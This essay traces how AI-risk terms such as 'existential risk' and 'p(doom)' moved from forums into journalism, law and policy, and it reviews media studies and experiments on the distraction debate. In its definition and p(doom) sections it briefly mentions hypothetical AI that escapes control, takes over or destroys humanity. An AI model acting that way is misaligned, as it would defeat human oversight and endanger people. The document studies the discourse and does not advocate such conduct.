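# How the Vocabulary of the AI-Risk Community Entered Journalism, Law and Government

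## The AI-risk community, its words, and how they travel

The AI-risk community is a loose network of forum writers, philosophers, researchers, donors and company staff who have treated advanced artificial intelligence (AI) as a possible cause of catastrophe since the early 2000s. Much of the language people now use to argue about AI began in this network or took its present meaning there. Examples are "existential risk", "alignment", "timelines" (forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive) and "p(doom)" (a person's estimate of the probability that AI ends in disaster). For years these words were used mainly by a few hundred specialists and their readers. Since 2023, newspapers, legislatures and governments have adopted many of them and later dropped some.

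### Forums, institutes, donors and companies

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest institutions in the network, in 2000. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, traces the modern field of alignment to him. Many prominent researchers say they joined the field because of his writings, including a very long piece of Harry Potter fan fiction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom was working on related questions at Oxford. His 2002 paper gave "existential risk" its technical definition, and a 2003 paper popularized the "paperclip maximizer", an imagined machine that ruins the world because its only goal is to make paperclips.

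Most of the discussion took place online. The blog Overcoming Bias started in 2006, and the forum LessWrong, which grew out of it, became the meeting place of the "rationalists", people who study how to reason better, many of whom worry about AI. In *EA Safety*, Rao (2026), who has blogged alongside this scene for nearly 20 years, recalls once finding its members mostly ignorable but now finds them "too big and consequential to safely ignore".

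The money came largely from effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that tries to direct donations to where they do the most good. Its members began with malaria nets and deworming, and later made AI one of their top priorities. The biggest donor is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* puts Coefficient's AI-safety grants at $400 million in 2025 and expects about $1 billion in 2026. The next biggest donors in 2025 were Longview Philanthropy, with $60 million, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances, with $35 million. These figures are best guesses and may count some sums twice, but they imply that Coefficient supplied nearly three quarters of the year's total. Applicants therefore have good reason to use its vocabulary.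 Coefficient is also the main funder of Transformer, so it funds some of the criticism of the network too.

The grants support university groups, training programmes and non-profits such as Redwood Research, Apollo Research and METR, which tests the most capable models. Companies began hiring from the same pool of people early. DeepMind, and later OpenAI, offered them time, computers and prestige that universities could not match. The field is still small, with roughly 1,100 people working on AI safety full time in 2025, up from about 400 three years before.

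*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a study from outside the network, describes it as one "epistemic community", meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Its members sustain it through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Many people who worry about AI are outside this community. Researchers in "AI ethics" focus on harms that AI systems already cause, and they have made some of the sharpest objections to the newer vocabulary.

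### Why so few people coined so many words

The AI-risk community coined terms partly because it was writing about machines that did not yet exist and needed names for them. The philosopher Amanda Askell, who later joined the AI company Anthropic, set out a fair test in *Against jargon* (2017): a new term is justified when the concept is useful, reasonably well defined and too long to spell out each time. Without the word "gold", for example, people would have to keep saying "that sparkly yellow stuff". A term is more useful the more its subject matters to the people discussing it, and the forms that advanced AI might take mattered a great deal to this community.

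The rationalists also believed in coining words. *Sapir-Whorf for Rationalists*, a LessWrong essay, argues that people who notice a new distinction store it in a word, that others learn to see the distinction by learning the word, and that a distinction without a word tends to get lost. The essay describes Yudkowsky's collected posts as a tool for fixing between 50 and 500 new concepts in a reader's head.

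The field was also isolated. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, told Transformer that until recently most academics wrote it off as "very fringe". Its researchers, in turn, did not publish in the usual machine-learning venues. When Krueger asked why, they said that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them, that they did not know how to write such papers, and that they were busy. Peer review takes months, which is a long time to someone who expects human-level AI within two years. But a referee from another field is the reader most likely to ask what a word means, and writers who skip peer review can go on for years using terms that nobody outside their circle has questioned.

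Some members saw problems with the community's private vocabulary. In the comments under *Sapir-Whorf for Rationalists*, one reader objected that the essay considered only the burden on the person who learns a word, and not the newcomers and critics who are kept away by so many new terms. The same reader had the impression, but admitted to having no data, that communities with a lot of private vocabulary are often unhealthy. Another pointed out that outsiders mostly meet an online community through its internal discussions, where nobody stops to explain anything.

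*Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) argues that the whole field of AI, not just the AI-risk community, has always chosen words partly for their persuasive force. John McCarthy coined "artificial intelligence" in 1955 as a provocative label to attract attention and money to a summer workshop. On this view, a term like "alignment" is useful to the people who use it because it has a narrow technical meaning for colleagues and a grander one for everyone else.

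### From forum post to official text

A word usually starts in a forum post or a paper, defined for readers who share most of the author's assumptions. Those readers are the first to spread it, by using it in their own posts. Nate Soares, who ran MIRI at the time, remarked in 2021 that phrasing is contagious, and that bystanders may pick up a way of talking without the way of thinking that produced it. This can happen even among people who use the forum.

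The word next enters documents from laboratories and think tanks, mostly because people change jobs and bring it with them. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* describes a typical career, in which a computer-science student reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, joins the forums, and goes to work at a company that builds language models. In their new jobs, such people write technical reports and policy papers, which often define the word as something measurable. Company lawyers and communications staff also influence the wording. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of reviewers who searched research papers and blog posts for anything unflattering.

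Open letters and interviews bring the word to the public, and they make the news because the people signing or speaking are famous scientists and heads of companies. An open letter has little room for definitions, since hundreds of people have to agree to its text. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a single sentence asking the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

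The terms next reach journalists, who rarely have more than a clause to explain one, and headline writers, who have even less room. LaCroix and colleagues give the example of "hallucination", a researchers' word for a model's false or invented output. The word appeared in headlines about whether AI systems hallucinate more or less than people do, although a language model has no perceptions that could go wrong.

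The vocabulary reaches official texts last, including statutes, summit declarations and the names of agencies. Civil servants, advisers and legislative drafters bring it there, and some of them come from the network. Paul Christiano, for example, worked at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, out of which METR grew, and became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A definition in a statute determines whom the law binds. If the statute leaves a term undefined, courts in many countries use its ordinary meaning. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance*, the Institute for Law & AI's review of 69 terms for advanced AI, warns that a judge may therefore read "frontier AI" differently from the experts who proposed the term.

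Many words take a shorter route, and some come from outside the AI-risk community. Researchers who wanted to build artificial general intelligence popularized the term "AGI". Stanford academics coined "foundation model" for large models that developers adapt to many uses. A word's common use in ministries is therefore not proof that it came from forum writers.

### What happens to the meaning on the way

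Words can narrow in meaning when they enter law or journalism. Drafters of laws need a clear threshold for deciding which companies are covered, so they may reduce an idea such as "the most capable models" to an amount of computation. Reporters who explain "existential risk" as "human extinction" leave out half of Bostrom's definition, which also covers a future in which people survive but their potential is destroyed.

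A word's meaning can also widen. In 2016 the psychologist Nick Haslam named the gradual expansion of words for harm "concept creep". *Concept Creep and Psychiatrization* (Haslam, Tse and De Deyne, 2021) illustrates it with the word "bullying". In the 1970s psychologists used the word for intentional, repeated aggression by stronger children against weaker ones. Later users stretched it in two directions. Horizontal creep added new kinds of behaviour, such as bullying among adults at work, shunning and online abuse. Vertical creep added milder behaviour, such as a single incident, an unintended slight, or an act against an equal or a superior. When a harm word shifts to exclude milder cases, researchers call the change contraction (*Have the concepts of ‘anxiety’ and ‘depression’ been normalized or pathologized?*).

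Haslam sees both benefit and harm in concept creep. A wider word lets people recognise suffering they used to overlook, but it can also make the gravest cases seem ordinary. When a word loses its specific meaning altogether and can describe almost any worry, "dilution" is a better name for the change.

The evidence for creep is good in psychology. In about 800,000 article abstracts from 1970 to 2018, researchers found that words such as "bullying", "trauma" and "addiction" became more frequent, and that some of them broadened in meaning. But a meta-analysis compared diagnoses of the same patients under successive editions of the American psychiatric manual and found no general loosening between 1980 and 2013, although the criteria for some conditions, including autism, did loosen. An official definition can apparently stay roughly the same while popular usage broadens, and this may also be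 true of definitions in AI statutes.

How far the theory applies to AI is less certain. Haslam's favoured explanation is a rise in sensitivity to harm over several decades, which fits badly with words that changed within three or four years while lobbyists and speechwriters were watching. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) finds both kinds of creep in the word "safety" and points to quicker causes: technology produces new harms that need a name, and political actors deliberately broaden a concept to make an issue look more serious.

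Sometimes a milder word replaces the original while the meaning stays the same. An official who would rather not defend "existential" in front of a parliamentary committee can write "catastrophic" or "serious" instead. A search for the old word can easily miss this, because it shows only that people stopped using the word, not whether they changed their minds or wanted to avoid an argument.

A word can also become a sign of group membership. The University of Stirling's *Jargon*, a short guide for behavioural scientists, separates jargon that names something otherwise nameless, such as "loss aversion", from jargon that replaces a plainer word and mainly shows who belongs. Soares conceded that useful shorthand can "morph into a tribal signal". Opponents also apply labels. Oxford University Press' *Oxford Word of the Year 2026* (2026) shortlists "doomerism", and its definition includes the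 view that catastrophe is inevitable and impossible to prevent. Opponents may well use the word for people who spend their careers trying to prevent a catastrophe, even though such people do not hold that view.

These changes can overlap. A word can also keep a narrow sense and a broad one at the same time, with speakers using whichever suits the audience. LaCroix and colleagues call this "glosslighting". The speaker benefits from the familiar meaning and, if someone objects, retreats to the technical one. Speakers can do this without intending to deceive.

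### Word, claim and policy

A minister who uses the phrase "existential risk" in a speech has adopted a term, but not necessarily the claim behind it. Adopting the claim would mean asserting, on the government's behalf, that AI might destroy humanity or its future. Adopting a policy that follows from the claim would mean, for example, passing a law, funding an institute or forbidding a kind of training.

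People often do one of these without the others. A newspaper can print a researcher's p(doom) without asserting anything about the odds. A parliament may order tests of AI models because its security services fear biological weapons, without ever mentioning existential risk. Company leaders have publicly endorsed the claim and continued to build AI. Transformer calls one version of this "safety-washing", in which executives warn of catastrophe, then use the warning to argue that they must build the technology first because they are the responsible ones.

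Each kind of adoption therefore needs its own evidence. A text search can find a word, but tracing a claim takes closer reading to see who is speaking and whether they endorse it or merely report it. Influence on policy is the hardest to show, because a rule that the AI-risk community wanted may have passed for reasons of trade, national security or child protection. The test is whether officials would have acted much the same without the community's argument. The introduction to *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* says that talk of existential risk appears regularly in the news and has spurred policymakers in Europe and America to turn to the community for solutions. The claim about news is easy to check, but the one about policymakers is causal, and press coverage alone cannot establish it.

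### Timeline, 2002 to December 2026

- 2002: Nick Bostrom defines "existential risk".
- 2007: Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin publish a book with the title *Artificial General Intelligence*.
- 2014: Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brings its title word to general readers, and MIRI puts "aligning" in the title of its research agenda.
- 2020: Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy posts a draft report on AI "timelines" to LessWrong.
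- May 2023: Heads of the leading AI companies sign the statement on "the risk of extinction from AI".
- July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI found the Frontier Model Forum.
- November 2023: The British government builds its AI Safety Summit around "frontier AI".
- December 2023: *The New York Times* explains "p(doom)" to its readers.
- August 2024: The EU's AI Act enters into force, with "general-purpose AI" as a central category.
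- February 2025: Britain renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.
- September 2025: California enacts the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.
- October 2025: An open letter calls for a ban on developing "superintelligence" until it is safe and the public agrees.
- December 2026: Oxford University Press reports that use of "doomerism" has nearly doubled in a year.

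## How "existential risk" changed meaning in the press

### The definitions

In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom sorted risks by scope and intensity. Scope is whether a risk threatens one person, a local population or all of humanity. Intensity is whether victims could recover from the harm, which makes it "endurable", or would be killed or have their lives permanently crippled, which makes it "terminal". A stolen car is a personal and endurable harm, a recession in one country is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is both global and terminal. Bostrom formally defined it as a risk whose bad outcome "would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

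Whether a disaster meets this definition depends on whether humanity could eventually recover, not on how many people die. Bostrom therefore excluded a conventional world war and a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years. By the same reasoning, a war that killed a billion people would not count if the survivors could rebuild. A world government that killed nobody could count if it ended all further progress and had surveillance or mind control good enough to make rebellion impossible. Bostrom compared this case to Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*.

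AI comes up under both halves of the definition. In one scenario, people ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating machine, killing them in the process. In another, a small group controls the first superintelligence and remakes the world to suit its own values. Intelligent life survives, but most of what it could have become is lost. The definition therefore depends on what one thinks humanity's potential is. Bostrom thought it included becoming "posthuman", so a society that lived on comfortably but could never take that step would have suffered an existential disaster. Many people who fear extinction would not consider that a disaster.

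Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, defined an existential catastrophe more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. It could result from extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilization, or an unrecoverable dystopia, a civilization "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value". Ord did not mean "humanity" to exclude animals or any species that might succeed ours, a point that Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity* discusses.

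Specialists began to drop the second half of the definition well before 2023. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, a 2015 essay from an institute for technology ethics, observed that writers more often used the term to mean human extinction. Even a research centre with "existential risk" in its name explained it that way on its website. *Extinction of the human species*, a scholarly review, treats "existential" and "extinction" risk as interchangeable for its purposes. Reporters who write "existential risk, meaning human extinction" are therefore using the term as many experts do.

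### Two letters and a speech

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers from powerful technologies, published an open letter. It asked laboratories to stop work for six months on models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. More than a hundred prominent AI professionals and business leaders signed. Westerstrand, Westerstrand and Koskinen (2024), in *Talking existential risk into being*, see the letter as the high point of a change in which business leaders joined scholars close to effective altruism, who had been warning about the threat for some time.

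The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement followed at the end of May. It lists AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and uses the word "extinction" rather than "existential risk". "Extinction" needs no definition, but it leaves out the permanent dictatorships and collapses that Bostrom and Ord counted as existential risks. The comparison is broader than "extinction", since humanity could recover from most pandemics and some nuclear wars.

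On 13 September the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen (2023), read the whole sentence to the European Parliament in her *2023 State of the Union Address*. She credited it to "hundreds of leading AI developers, academics and experts" and gave no odds of her own, but she introduced it by warning against underestimating "the very real threats". She then asked for an international panel on AI like the one on climate change, and for quick adoption of the AI Act. The Commission had proposed the Act, her main legislative request, before either letter existed, so the letters cannot have prompted it. ANSA (2023), the Italian news agency, led its report with the panel and mentioned the extinction warning later.

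Other writers soon supplied the missing phrase. *Big bang, low bar*, a journal article on how public debate handles risk, asks whether AI poses "existential risks to humanity" and notes that the question had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the president's lectern in the European Parliament. Westerstrand and colleagues discuss both open letters under the heading "Existential Threat Argument". They define this as the claim that machines smarter than people are possible, perhaps inevitable, and could lead to human extinction if nobody controls them. This is narrower than Bostrom's definition because it omits survivable dystopias and people using AI as a weapon.

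### What the phrase referred to

Interviews, news reports and opinion pieces from 2023 and 2024 used "existential risk" in several senses. In three of them, the meaning was close to extinction. In April 2024 the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell complained to *El País* about the focus on "existential threats to humanity", by which she meant AI systems that escape control and destroy humanity. She called this claim very unlikely and speculative. *Nature*'s editorial of June 2023, which attacked "fearmongering narratives about existential risks", was also about "doomsday". A week later *The Washington Post* used "apocalypse" in a headline and, as *Big bang, low bar* recounts, called existential risk from AI "a purely hypothetical risk".

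Other uses of the term in the press are vaguer. In its coverage of the 2023 British AI Safety Summit, *The Guardian* quoted Aidan Gomez, head of the AI company Cohere, objecting to the attention existential risk was getting. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues say in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) that Gomez used "existential threats", "doomsday scenarios" and "long-term risks" interchangeably. But a long-term risk can be small, and someone who expects human-level AI within three years does not think of extinction as long-term. In *MIT Technology Review*, also in 2023, Tate Ryan-Mosley reported on experts who wanted less talk of existential threats and more of misinformation, biased outputs and lost privacy. In that article, "existential threats" mostly means speculative harms, as opposed to those that have already happened.

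Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, used the term in yet another sense. In 2016 he had dismissed the idea that AI would wipe out humanity, asking whether people wouldn't notice and turn the computers off. At a *Wall Street Journal* conference in 2023 he said that AI does pose an existential risk, but he was thinking mainly of misuse by malicious people, not a superintelligence. Such misuse could be existential in Bostrom's sense if it killed everyone, but it could also be a very large crime that humanity survives, and a listener can't tell from the phrase alone which is meant.

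"Existential" also has an ordinary business sense, in which an existential threat to a company or trade is one that might put it out of business. A reporter can call chatbots an existential threat to publishers without having heard of Bostrom. This use comes from the everyday meaning of the adjective, so it is not really a dilution of the philosophers' term. But it makes searches unreliable, because a count of articles containing "AI" and "existential" would combine articles about the end of humanity with articles about threats to businesses such as search advertising.

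Reporters could not have found a consistent usage among the experts either. Swoboda and colleagues found that both sides of the debate often use "extreme", "catastrophic" and "existential" as synonyms. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known scientists to warn of extinction, uses them this way in an article on "catastrophic risk". An overview by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues uses both "catastrophic" and "existential" without explaining the difference, and Joseph Carlsmith's essay on whether power-seeking AI is an existential risk never defines the term. Among the critics, Joy Buolamwini's book *Unmasking AI* moves from lethal weapons to individual deaths to structural violence without clearly separating them. This inconsistency matters in practice now that some laws attach numerical thresholds to "catastrophic risk". Swoboda and colleagues propose restricting "existential risk" to extinction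 because the current debate is mostly about that, though they know that philosophers also include collapse and dystopia.

The meaning of "existential risk" narrowed when people stopped counting futures in which humanity survives but loses its potential. It also widened, through what Haslam calls vertical creep, as people applied the term to disasters short of extinction or to anything far off and uncertain. The narrowing is easier to document, and it began among specialists. Some later writers have kept more of the original meaning. In *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025), the critic El Louadi applies "existential-risk" to predictions that superintelligence will destroy humanity or make it obsolete, and obsolescence is closer than extinction to Bostrom's idea of lost potential.

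### What news outlets cover

The best evidence on how coverage changed comes from Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*. They collected 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites, covering the six months on either side of ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022. Software labelled the "frames" in 49,120 sentences about AI. A frame is a type of situation that a word calls up, together with its participants. The verb "warn", for example, calls up a warning, with a speaker and a topic. This method catches more than a search for one phrase, because different words can call up the same frame.

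The average number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842. The share with at least one frame of danger rose from 37.7% to 44.8%, and warnings became about three times as common relative to other frames. Ryazanov and colleagues also had two people read 400 of the danger sentences, half from each period. These readers judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% and 31% of the sentences from before the launch, and in 64% and 67.5% of those from after it. Much of the increase came from particular abuses such as fraud, but very broad or unspecified threats also roughly doubled, from 13% to 28% by one reader's count and from 16% to 30.5% by the other's. Articles increasingly mentioned "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining what they were.

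This is consistent with dilution but does not measure it. The sample ended on 31 May 2023, so it includes the pause letter but almost none of the reaction to the extinction statement. It also leaves out newspapers behind paywalls, such as *The New York Times*, where much of the argument among experts took place. The researchers did not try to prove that ChatGPT caused the change.

Two later studies examined which risks get the most coverage. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used the language model GPT-4o to identify and classify the harms described in English-language articles from national news outlets in 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. Of the 16,312 articles that reported any harm, 50.6% mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political deception, 32.9% mentioned legal and rights-related risks such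 as discrimination and loss of privacy, and 7.24% mentioned existential risks. The share mentioning existential risks was higher in right-leaning outlets (9.1%) than in left-leaning ones (6.8%). By region, it was highest in Europe and the Middle East and lowest in Africa.

These percentages are rough. Across all categories, GPT-4o scored 0.60 for agreement with human coders, where 1 is perfect agreement, although the researchers kept only the categories in which it found at least 70% of the relevant cases. Their "existential" category is also broad, covering the end of the human race, AI that works against human interests, and a loss of control that leads to war, cyber conflict or the use of nuclear weapons. An article about a military accident might therefore count as existential even if nobody in it thought humanity was at stake.

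In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, the same team (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) found a sharper political difference in the content of the coverage. They studied 12,385 articles from six countries, using a standard list of seven kinds of AI risk. One kind, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", appeared in about a fifth of the American articles. Under this heading, left-leaning American outlets wrote about unreliable products, such as a chatbot with crude guardrails that users can easily break, while right-leaning outlets wrote about mass harm, extinction and loss of control over civilization. This contrast is some evidence against the assumption that fear of extinction is mainly a concern of the political left, but only about 6% of the 7,893 American articles came from right-leaning outlets, so a few publications could account for much of it.

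None of these three studies counts the phrase "existential risk" over time. They measure frames and topics, using the researchers' own classifications. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, 2026), which analyses millions of newspaper articles and social-media posts, cites an earlier division of AI news into four narratives, one of which is existential risk. Either the narrative or the phrase can appear without the other. The May 2023 statement, for example, contained the narrative but not the phrase.

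### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

The most common objection to the phrase is that it draws attention away from harms that AI already causes. In interviews for *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, conducted before ChatGPT's release, experts already worried that stories about superintelligence distract people from more pressing matters. One pointed out that vivid thought experiments make the subject easy to talk about, but that this does not make it the greatest risk.

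In 2023 critics also questioned who benefits from talk of existential risk. *Nature*'s editors wrote that talk of doomsday encourages nations to race for AI, which brings AI companies investment and weakens calls for regulation. They added that it lets a narrow group of executives dominate the debate. Timnit Gebru, a prominent AI-ethics researcher, was suspicious of people who put large sums into AI companies and then warned the public about AI. On 30 October, two days before the British summit, 122 non-governmental organizations told Prime Minister Rishi Sunak in an open letter that industry voices were too dominant and that the summit neglected the people these organizations represented.

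Westerstrand and colleagues give the objection a theoretical basis. They assume that people partly create a technology by how they talk about it, because talk guides funding, research and law. They then apply three tests from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas: whether a statement is true, whether the speaker sincerely means it, and whether it respects the norms shared by those concerned. A statement that fails any of these tests is a move in a "strategic game" rather than an honest attempt to reach agreement. They judge that the extinction argument has problems on all three counts and risks moving attention and funds from existing systems to a hypothetical one.

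The theory explains well why word choice matters, but the case on the first test is weaker. It depends largely on the claim that intelligence and consciousness are not properties of matter, so copying the workings of a brain would not produce a mind. The fear of extinction requires only a machine that can make plans and carry them out against people's wishes, whether or not it is conscious, and a philosophical argument about minds does not rule that out.

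*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, which discusses the global South, makes a different criticism. It accepts that existential risks deserve some attention but questions ranking them first. Wealthy countries, it argues, may use the framing to justify more investment while people elsewhere bear the burdens. It also argues that the usual list of immediate harms fails to describe what AI does in poorer countries, so replacing one set of priorities with the other would not resolve its objection.

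Swoboda and colleagues broke the distraction argument into steps to test it. In their reconstruction, talk of existential risk is supposed to have four effects: more hype and investment, public debates dominated by executives who want to regulate themselves, companies that steer discussion towards the future, and politicians who write laws for future systems. These effects are then supposed to take attention from present harms. Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment soared but think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. They point out that executives were influential long before anyone talked about AI and extinction, and that executives in industries such as tobacco usually played dangers down. They also reject the assumption that more attention to one problem must mean less for another.

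The paper concludes that the argument is "largely unsupported", although it concedes that some trade-offs are real. Removing bias from training data, for example, may do nothing to prevent extinction. Co-author Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper does not come from a neutral party. Readers can still check its reasoning, and the critics had not supplied the evidence their causal claims needed.

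Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity, a second read about its immediate harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

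The existential headlines made people think AI more capable of causing an existential disaster, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the critics were right, the same headlines should have lowered people's ratings of immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. The table shows the results for those harms. The last column gives P-values corrected for the large number of tests, and researchers usually treat a value below 0.05 as evidence that a result is not due to chance.

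| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment and scale | Change in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | February, 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | June, 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | June, 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | May, 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | June, 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | May, 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | June, 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

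Only one of the seven results supports the critics' prediction. In May, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The larger June experiment did not reproduce this result, but its participants were all American, so nobody retested it among British people, who made up half of the May sample. Every group in the June experiment thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

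Readers took more from the study than it contains. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes claimed only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, stated that the distraction claim "simply is not true".

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy groups and a think tank, report that messages about existential risk have not produced lasting public engagement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and cannot connect extinction to their own lives. Messages about jobs, relationships or mental health raise concern more. If this is right, talk of existential risk is unlikely to distract the public, and the AI-risk community has its own reason to use the phrase less.

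The experiments provide little evidence about legislators. A participant who has just read five headlines can give two problems a high rating without having to choose between them. A committee chair has to divide a fixed number of hearings and a small staff among many problems, under pressure from lobbyists that lasts for years. Testing whether the warnings distracted legislators would require comparing hearings, bills and budgets before and after 2023, and estimating what legislators would have done without the warnings.

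The available evidence is limited to examples. Swoboda and colleagues note that in 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and lost jobs. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers. In September 2025, California passed a law on the most powerful models, in addition to its earlier laws on deepfakes.

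The British summit of November 2023 is a better example for the critics. Swoboda and colleagues defend its emphasis on existential risk as normal for an international meeting, just as climate summits spend more time on warming than on habitat loss. But a two-day summit has a limited agenda and guest list, so time spent on one danger is unavailable for another. The 122 organizations that wrote to Sunak were complaining about this.

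## How "p(doom)" went from a forum comment to Congress

A person's "p(doom)" is the probability they assign to AI causing an existential disaster. AI has never caused one, so nobody can calculate that probability from past cases, the way an insurer calculates the chance of a house fire. It is a personal judgment, and well-informed people's judgments differ widely.

### From a sceptic's comment to the newspapers

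The earliest known use of "p(doom)" is in a comment the programmer Tim Tyler posted on LessWrong on 25 May 2009, under a post called "This Failing Earth". Tyler wrote that humanity's position seemed rather good and wondered why people had so consistently overestimated "p(doom)". He suspected their motives, reasoning that people who want to save the world need it to be in danger and that frightening forecasts attract attention. That comment was about the end of the world in general, but in 2010 Tyler applied the term to AI. He warned that MIRI, as an organization that wanted donations to save the world, was a poor place to ask about p(doom). LessWrong's readers voted the 2010 comment down.

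*Not Even Wrong*, a Cosmos Institute essay against the term "p(doom)", traces it to an inside joke among rationalists in the late 2000s. Tyler's comments read more like a dissenter's complaint than a joke.

Members of the community were already giving such numbers without the abbreviation. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a range of 5% to 50% in a 2011 LessWrong interview, and in his 2020 book Ord put the risk from AI over the next century at one in ten. The abbreviation appeared again in late 2021, when Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind, used it in a conversation that MIRI published. Shah may have heard it in private or come up with it independently.

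Journalists began explaining "p(doom)" in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. On 30 May, the day the Center for AI Safety published its sentence on extinction, NPR's *Mitigating the risk of AI should be a global priority* (2023) told listeners that people in AI safety used the phrase "all the time". The reporter, Bobby Allyn, said that for some experts the doom was AI taking over a power grid, for others mass job loss, and for others the misinformation already spreading on social media. None of these would normally count as an existential catastrophe, so one of the first broadcasts to explain the term shows horizontal creep, in Haslam's sense.

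In July the philosopher Nir Eisikovits mentioned the term in *The 'existential danger' from AI isn't like an atomic bomb* (2023) as a label for predictions that executives and safety researchers had been making for months. A week later *AI's dark in-joke* (2023), from Australia's ABC News, defined it more narrowly than NPR had, as the likelihood that AI turns on humanity, whether by its own choice or because people deploy it that way. The article described "doom" as the more subjective half of the term.

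Kevin Roose explained p(doom) in *The New York Times* on 6 December 2023, and other outlets followed within a day. Fast Company's *P(doom) is AI's latest apocalypse metric* (2023) offered to show readers how to calculate their "score" from zero to 100. Calling it a score turns an estimate about the world into a description of the person who makes it. Business Insider wrote that a high p(doom) "means you're a doomer", someone who thinks AI is developing too fast and too recklessly. This added a political opinion to the estimate, since someone can expect catastrophe without holding any view on how fast AI should be developed.

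The term kept spreading in both its narrow and loose senses. The Spectator's *The AI apocalypse is the least of our worries* called it a "pseudo-scientific" way to say how strongly one believes that a superintelligence will kill all humans in the coming decades. The University of Southern California's *What's your p(doom)?* (2025) describes an assignment there in which students calculate and defend their own figure, with "doom" covering social, environmental, political or economic collapse. Lina Khan, a former chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, has given a figure of about 15%. In 2024 the Australian rock band King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard named its record label p(doom) Records.

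### What one number leaves out

To interpret a p(doom), a listener has to know what counts as doom, by what date, and on what assumptions. Suppose someone believes there is a 60% chance of AGI by 2040. If AGI arrives by then, they think there is a 20% chance that it takes over, and if it takes over, a 50% chance that humanity dies out. This person could truthfully give any of these answers:

| What the person takes the question to mean | Calculation | p(doom) |
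|---|---|---|
| Will AI take over, if AGI arrives by 2040? | 0.2 | 20% |
| Will AGI arrive by 2040 and take over? | 0.6 × 0.2 | 12% |
| Will AGI arrive by 2040, take over and cause extinction? | 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.5 | 6% |

People can also agree on a number while disagreeing about almost all the assumptions behind it. Someone would also answer 6% if they were certain that AGI will arrive by 2040, gave takeover only a 6% chance and assumed that a takeover would kill everyone.

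A p(doom) estimate depends on the period it covers as much as on the event it describes. In the LessWrong post *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024), Isaac King points out that some people mean the next five to ten years and others the next 80 to 200. According to King, the podcaster Lex Fridman means the chance that AI ever kills us. Fridman has put it at 10%. Evan Hubinger, who leads a research team at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade at over 10%. The two figures are close, but a risk of 10% per decade, if it stayed constant, would add up to about 65% over a century (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

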